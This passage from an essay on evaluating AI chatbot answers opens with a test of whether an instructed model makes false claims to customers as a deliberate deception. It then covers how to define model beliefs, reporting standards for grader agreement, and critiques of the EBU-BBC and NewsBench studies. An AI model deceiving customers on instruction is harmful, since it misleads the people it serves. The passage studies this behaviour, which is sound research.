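The instruction clearly causes the false claim. The last row suggests that the claim also depends on whether the customer could believe it, as we would expect from an attempt to deceive. This result isn't proof, because mentioning the notice may also have drawn the model's attention to it. Smith and colleagues propose a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors.

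### If models have no beliefs

Ren and colleagues define a model's beliefs by its behaviour. Their definition responds to some people's objection that a language model can't lie because it only produces likely text and has no beliefs to contradict. They count a model as believing a claim if it states the claim when nothing pushes it to do otherwise and its answers to related questions are consistent with it. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Larger models passed such consistency checks more often. Smith and colleagues similarly hold that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps us predict what it does.

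This makes the label usable but answers only part of the objection. Smith and colleagues note that a model's apparent beliefs change with context far more than a person's do, and that we know much less about its goals than about a person's. A chatbot also does little except talk, so its actions can rarely show which of two conflicting statements it believed. Different beliefs may fit the same answers equally well.

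For a published figure, it is better to write that a model "contradicted its own neutral answers" than that it "lied", because readers who think models have no beliefs can still accept and check a count of contradictions.

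## What a report of expert grading should disclose

Readers can judge an error rate only by what the team publishes about the grading. The EBU, for example, published no figures on how well its journalists agreed. Several fields have reporting standards meant to prevent such gaps, which list the facts that every paper of a certain kind should contain. These standards don't tell researchers how to run a study, so a badly run study can follow one perfectly, but readers will be able to see the problems.

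### What the existing standards require

In *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002) offered guidelines for measuring and reporting agreement between raters. They criticised researchers for relying on percent agreement, which they considered too generous. Krippendorff replied in *Reliability in Content Analysis* that there were many misconceptions about how the coefficients behave. That dispute is another reason to publish the counts behind a coefficient as well as its name and value.

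The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in health research in 2011, set the most detailed requirements for reporting agreement. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the 15 items. Researchers should state how many raters and units they had, how they chose them, and what training and experience the raters had. They should also describe what the raters knew, whether they worked independently, and how well they agreed, with a measure of uncertainty. Finally, they should specify which population of raters the study is about. For the EBU, that would have meant stating whether the results should hold for any competent journalist or only for those at public broadcasters.

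Oster and colleagues found the GRRAS list useful but incomplete. In their project, three specialists diagnosed each biopsy independently, then re-examined the disputed ones together at a shared microscope until they agreed. Those diagnoses were to be the standard for judging about 200 other pathologists, so readers needed to know how the specialists had reached them. GRRAS had no item for describing that process, and the team suggested adding one.

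GRRAS also uses "reliability" in a narrower sense than content analysts do, to mean how well ratings tell units apart. It uses "agreement" to mean how often ratings are identical. When errors are rare, agreement can be high even if reliability is low, so a report that gives only the percentage of identical ratings can fail to reveal low reliability.

An update to GRRAS, called GRRAS-COSMIN, is in preparation. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) describe the literature review that will inform it in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*. They plan to exclude data on the reliability of automated systems, so the new version may not help much with AI graders.

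CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is the closest standard to this subject and covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, developed it from a survey of 531 people and three meetings of a 48-member panel. CHART requires researchers to define what counts as a correct answer and to state how many people evaluated the answers, who they were, and whether they knew which chatbot they were judging. Researchers must also publish all the chatbot's responses.

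CHART has no item on agreement between evaluators. It mentions reproducibility only for the chatbot's responses. A paper could satisfy every item without disclosing that two physicians contradicted each other on a third of the answers. The omission seems serious in a checklist for studies whose results often depend on physicians' opinions.

In language technology, the Human Evaluation Datasheet is a form on which researchers record who their evaluators were, how they trained them and whether they measured agreement.

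### How often researchers comply

Content analysts were slow to adopt even the most basic requirement, reporting some measure of agreement. In one leading journalism journal, 56% of content analyses published from 1971 to 1995 reported one, as did 74% of a sample from 1998 to 2004. Of the 200 studies from the mid-1990s that Lombard and colleagues examined, 69% reported an assessment of reliability, but only 41% gave a result for each variable. Readers of the others couldn't tell whether the raters had hardly agreed on one of the variables despite a good overall figure.

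Early studies of health chatbots often left out even facts that were easy to record. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 of them and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. Most didn't give enough information to identify the model.

The ReproHum project tried to repeat published human evaluations of language technology. Its researchers reported in 2023 that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical enough to repeat and had enough information available. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made it doubtful whether repeating them was worthwhile. Better disclosure wouldn't have removed those flaws, but readers could have found them sooner.

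Reporting standards seem to help. Huo's and Oster's teams both cite research showing that reporting improved after earlier guidelines were published. GRRAS is widely known, and one of the two articles that introduced it had 1,557 citations by July 2025, though a paper can cite GRRAS without following it.

### A disclosure list for graded AI answers

The list below combines these standards with items that the EBU-BBC study and similar projects show are necessary. The label "Proposal" marks items that neither GRRAS nor CHART specifically requires.

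| What to publish | Why readers need it | Origin | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full codebook, in every language that raters used | Another team can't repeat the grading without it, and a translation can shift the severity threshold. | CHART for the definition of a correct answer; the full text and translations are a proposal | Essential |
| The raters' number, training and experience, and any stake in the result | Expertise and interests can both affect labels. | GRRAS and CHART; the raters' stake is a proposal | Essential |
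| What raters knew about the system's identity and each other's labels | Either can change a grade. | GRRAS and CHART | Essential |
| Units per rater and raters per unit | A few people may have produced most of the labels. | GRRAS for the totals; the spread across raters is a proposal | Essential |
| The size of the overlap set and how the team chose it | Agreement on doubtful answers doesn't carry over to ordinary ones. | GRRAS | Essential |
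| Agreement on each label before discussion, with intervals | Discussion creates agreement that a new pair of raters wouldn't have. | GRRAS and content analysis | Essential |
| The same figures for each language and institution | One group may apply the codebook differently. | Proposal | Desirable |
| The rule for settling disagreements | The final label may be one person's opinion. | Suggested by Oster and colleagues | Essential |
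| How many labels changed after checking, and in which direction | A check of flagged answers alone lowers the rate. | Proposal | Essential |
| The headline figure under a stricter and a looser threshold | Readers may draw the line elsewhere. | Proposal | Essential if the scale allows it |
| Every individual label, with a code for each rater | Others can then recalculate everything above. | GRRAS ("if possible") and CHART | Desirable |

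CHART asks authors to declare conflicts of interest, but a study's raters are often not its authors. A physician who grades a chatbot may work for a clinic that sells it, and a journalist may work for a publisher that is suing the chatbot's developer. A report can usually disclose such ties in one sentence about the raters' employers.

The team should also say whether raters knew which answers belonged to the overlap set. Oster and colleagues warn that clinicians may change their opinions on a test set to match what they think is the right response, and may perform differently than in their everyday work. Raters may likewise grade an answer with unusual care if they know someone will check it. Mixing the overlap set in with the other answers prevents this without adding work.

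Publishing individual labels is desirable but not required, because it can cause trouble for the raters. A newsroom with two raters can't really hide who gave which grade, and a journalist who graded answers about a war or a political leader may not want the public to know their grades. The team could release the labels without naming the newsroom, or share them only with researchers who ask.

### The list applied to two studies

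The next table shows what the EBU-BBC report and *NewsBench* disclose. An empty entry means the document doesn't give the information, though the team may still have it.

| Item | EBU-BBC report | *NewsBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | All the questions, and the rating definitions for accuracy. It describes the briefing materials but doesn't reproduce them. | A summary of the rules. The full flowcharts for neutrality are proprietary. |
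| Raters and stake | 271 journalists from 22 named broadcasters | Types of expert, with examples, but no total number. Panels had to span a range of professional and intellectual views. |
| Blinding | Assistants anonymised | – |
| Workload | Totals only | At least two experts per item in the test sets |
| Overlap set | – | About 150 sources, 300 claims, 160 answers for neutrality and 100 for political lean |
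| Agreement | – | Alpha with a 95% interval for all five labels |
| Agreement by language or institution | – | – |
| Settling disagreements | Comparison with similar cases and, where needed, consultation with the journalist and central team | A senior expert decides |
| Changes after checking | The procedure, but no count | The effect of revised guidelines on agreement for one label, but no count of changed labels |
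| Other thresholds | Results with and without "some issues" | – |
| Individual labels | Counts for each assistant | – |

An outsider can recalculate the EBU's results with a lower threshold but can't estimate how far another panel would have agreed. *NewsBench* reports rater agreement, but nobody outside the company that produced it can apply its neutrality rules to a new answer.

*NewsBench* also shows why a report should disclose agreement for each label. Its introduction calls the editorial standards "highly reliable across expert annotators", which is fair for sorting sources by type but not for checking claims, where alpha was 0.39. Readers can see the difference because Wilde and colleagues published every coefficient, and they describe agreement on claims as only moderate where they report it.

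They also report agreement separately for the material used to refine the guidelines and for new material. Agreement was lower on the new material for four of the five labels. The largest drop was for state control of news outlets, from 0.93 to 0.69. The intervals overlap, so some of these drops may be due to chance, but reporting only the figures for the refinement material would have made the codebook look better than it probably is.

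Disclosing who graded what is just as important when the grader is an AI. *NewsBench* grades claims with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Among the four AI systems tested, it found no false claims in 91.1% of answers from ChatGPT, which ranked first, and 75.4% of answers from Gemini, which ranked second. ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.5, an overlap readers can see only because the paper names the grading models. ChatGPT may have been the most accurate system, but a grader built on the same model may also share its mistakes and let them pass. The published validation pools answers from several companies' models, so it can't show whether the grader was equally strict with each.

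The ranking of models can also depend on whether errors are counted by answer or by claim. Claude and Grok both did poorly on this test, with at least one false claim in 41.1% of Claude's answers and 42.9% of Grok's. But a larger share of Claude's individual claims were false, at 4.30% against 3.62% for Grok. Wilde and colleagues report both measures, so the choice of unit doesn't hide either result.

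*NewsBench* shows why a report should record changes to labels. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI grader had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the grader was right or the claim was identifiably ambiguous. One was the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Correcting the experts' labels after such a review can raise the grader's score but never lower it, so a report should give the score from before any corrections. The paper appears to do this, since it calculates the scores from the adjudicated labels and describes the review separately.

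The missing count of changes is a bigger problem for the EBU-BBC report, because each organisation was responsible for the quality of its own data. If one team had removed a third of its journalists' significant ratings and another had removed none, that alone could have produced a large gap between their results. A table of how many labels each team raised and lowered would show whether this happened.

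### What an overlap set would cost

The EBU's journalists could spend several hours on one answer, but that was presumably typical of hard answers, not average ones, so it is safer to calculate the cost for a range of grading times.

Suppose each of 22 institutions has a second journalist regrade ten of its answers, chosen at random, and also grades ten answers that all the institutions share. The regraded answers measure agreement within each institution, and the shared ones allow a rough comparison between institutions. This adds 22 × 20 = 440 gradings to the EBU's 2,709, an increase of 16%. The last column assumes an hour of a journalist's time costs €50.

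| Average time per answer | Extra hours in total | Extra hours per institution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 440 | 20 | €22,000 |
| 2 hours | 880 | 40 | €44,000 |
| 4 hours | 1,760 | 80 | €88,000 |

The project would also have to translate the ten shared answers into up to 13 languages. Even so, at two hours per answer, each institution would need one journalist for about one working week.

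The project would then have 220 answers with two independent labels. If the raters agreed as well as the earlier pair who each flagged 20 answers in 100, kappa would be 0.50, with an interval from about 0.36 to 0.64. That interval would rule out both excellent agreement and near-random labels. Ten answers per institution are too few to judge any one newsroom, so the project should publish those results as counts rather than separate coefficients.

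The EBU's project could have done most of this within its existing budget. Dropping the 353 answers to custom questions would have freed much of the time, but the broadcasters would have lost useful examples. Asking 25 core questions instead of 30 would have been a smaller loss. It would have freed about 460 gradings, more than the overlap set needs, and widened the margin of error around the 45% figure by only about 0.2 percentage points.

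The EBU wants future rounds to be larger and more regular, and says the method now relies heavily on human journalists. If AI graders take over some of the work, the project will need double-graded answers anyway to validate those graders.

### Small and urgent studies

One could object that a long list of required disclosures will stop people from doing small studies, or delay urgent ones until the results no longer matter. A local newspaper might have two reporters and a week to check what chatbots tell voters. If it has to meet a medical journal's standards, it may not run the study, and voters would be worse off.

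The team already knows most of the essential items, however. It has a codebook, or at least a page of instructions. It knows who graded the answers, whom they work for, what they could see and who decided the final grades. If it checks the labels, it can count the changes as it makes them. Writing all this down takes an afternoon. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a September 2026 test of AI answers about the US elections, was urgent work, yet it has separate parts on writing the prompts, establishing the correct answers, coding the responses and the study's limitations.

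The overlap set is the only essential item that takes much extra work, and a small study can keep it small. With 30 double-graded answers and the same level of agreement as before, the interval for kappa would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which is nearly useless as an estimate. But two reporters can each grade 30 short answers in a day or two, and doing so will probably reveal any rule they read in completely different ways. Publishing the four counts also lets later studies with the same codebook add their own, so several small projects can together produce a usable figure.

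A stronger objection to publishing the full codebook is that AI companies could train their models to satisfy it. That worry is reasonable if the rules reward superficial features, such as the presence of a link. But if a rule describes what a good answer does, such as correcting a false assumption in the question, a model that learns to follow it has improved. A team that fears gaming can keep some test questions secret and still publish the rules.

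If a team can't double-grade even 30 answers, its study can still be worth publishing, but the report should state the limitation next to the error rate, not in an appendix: "One person graded each answer, and we don't know how often a second person would have agreed."
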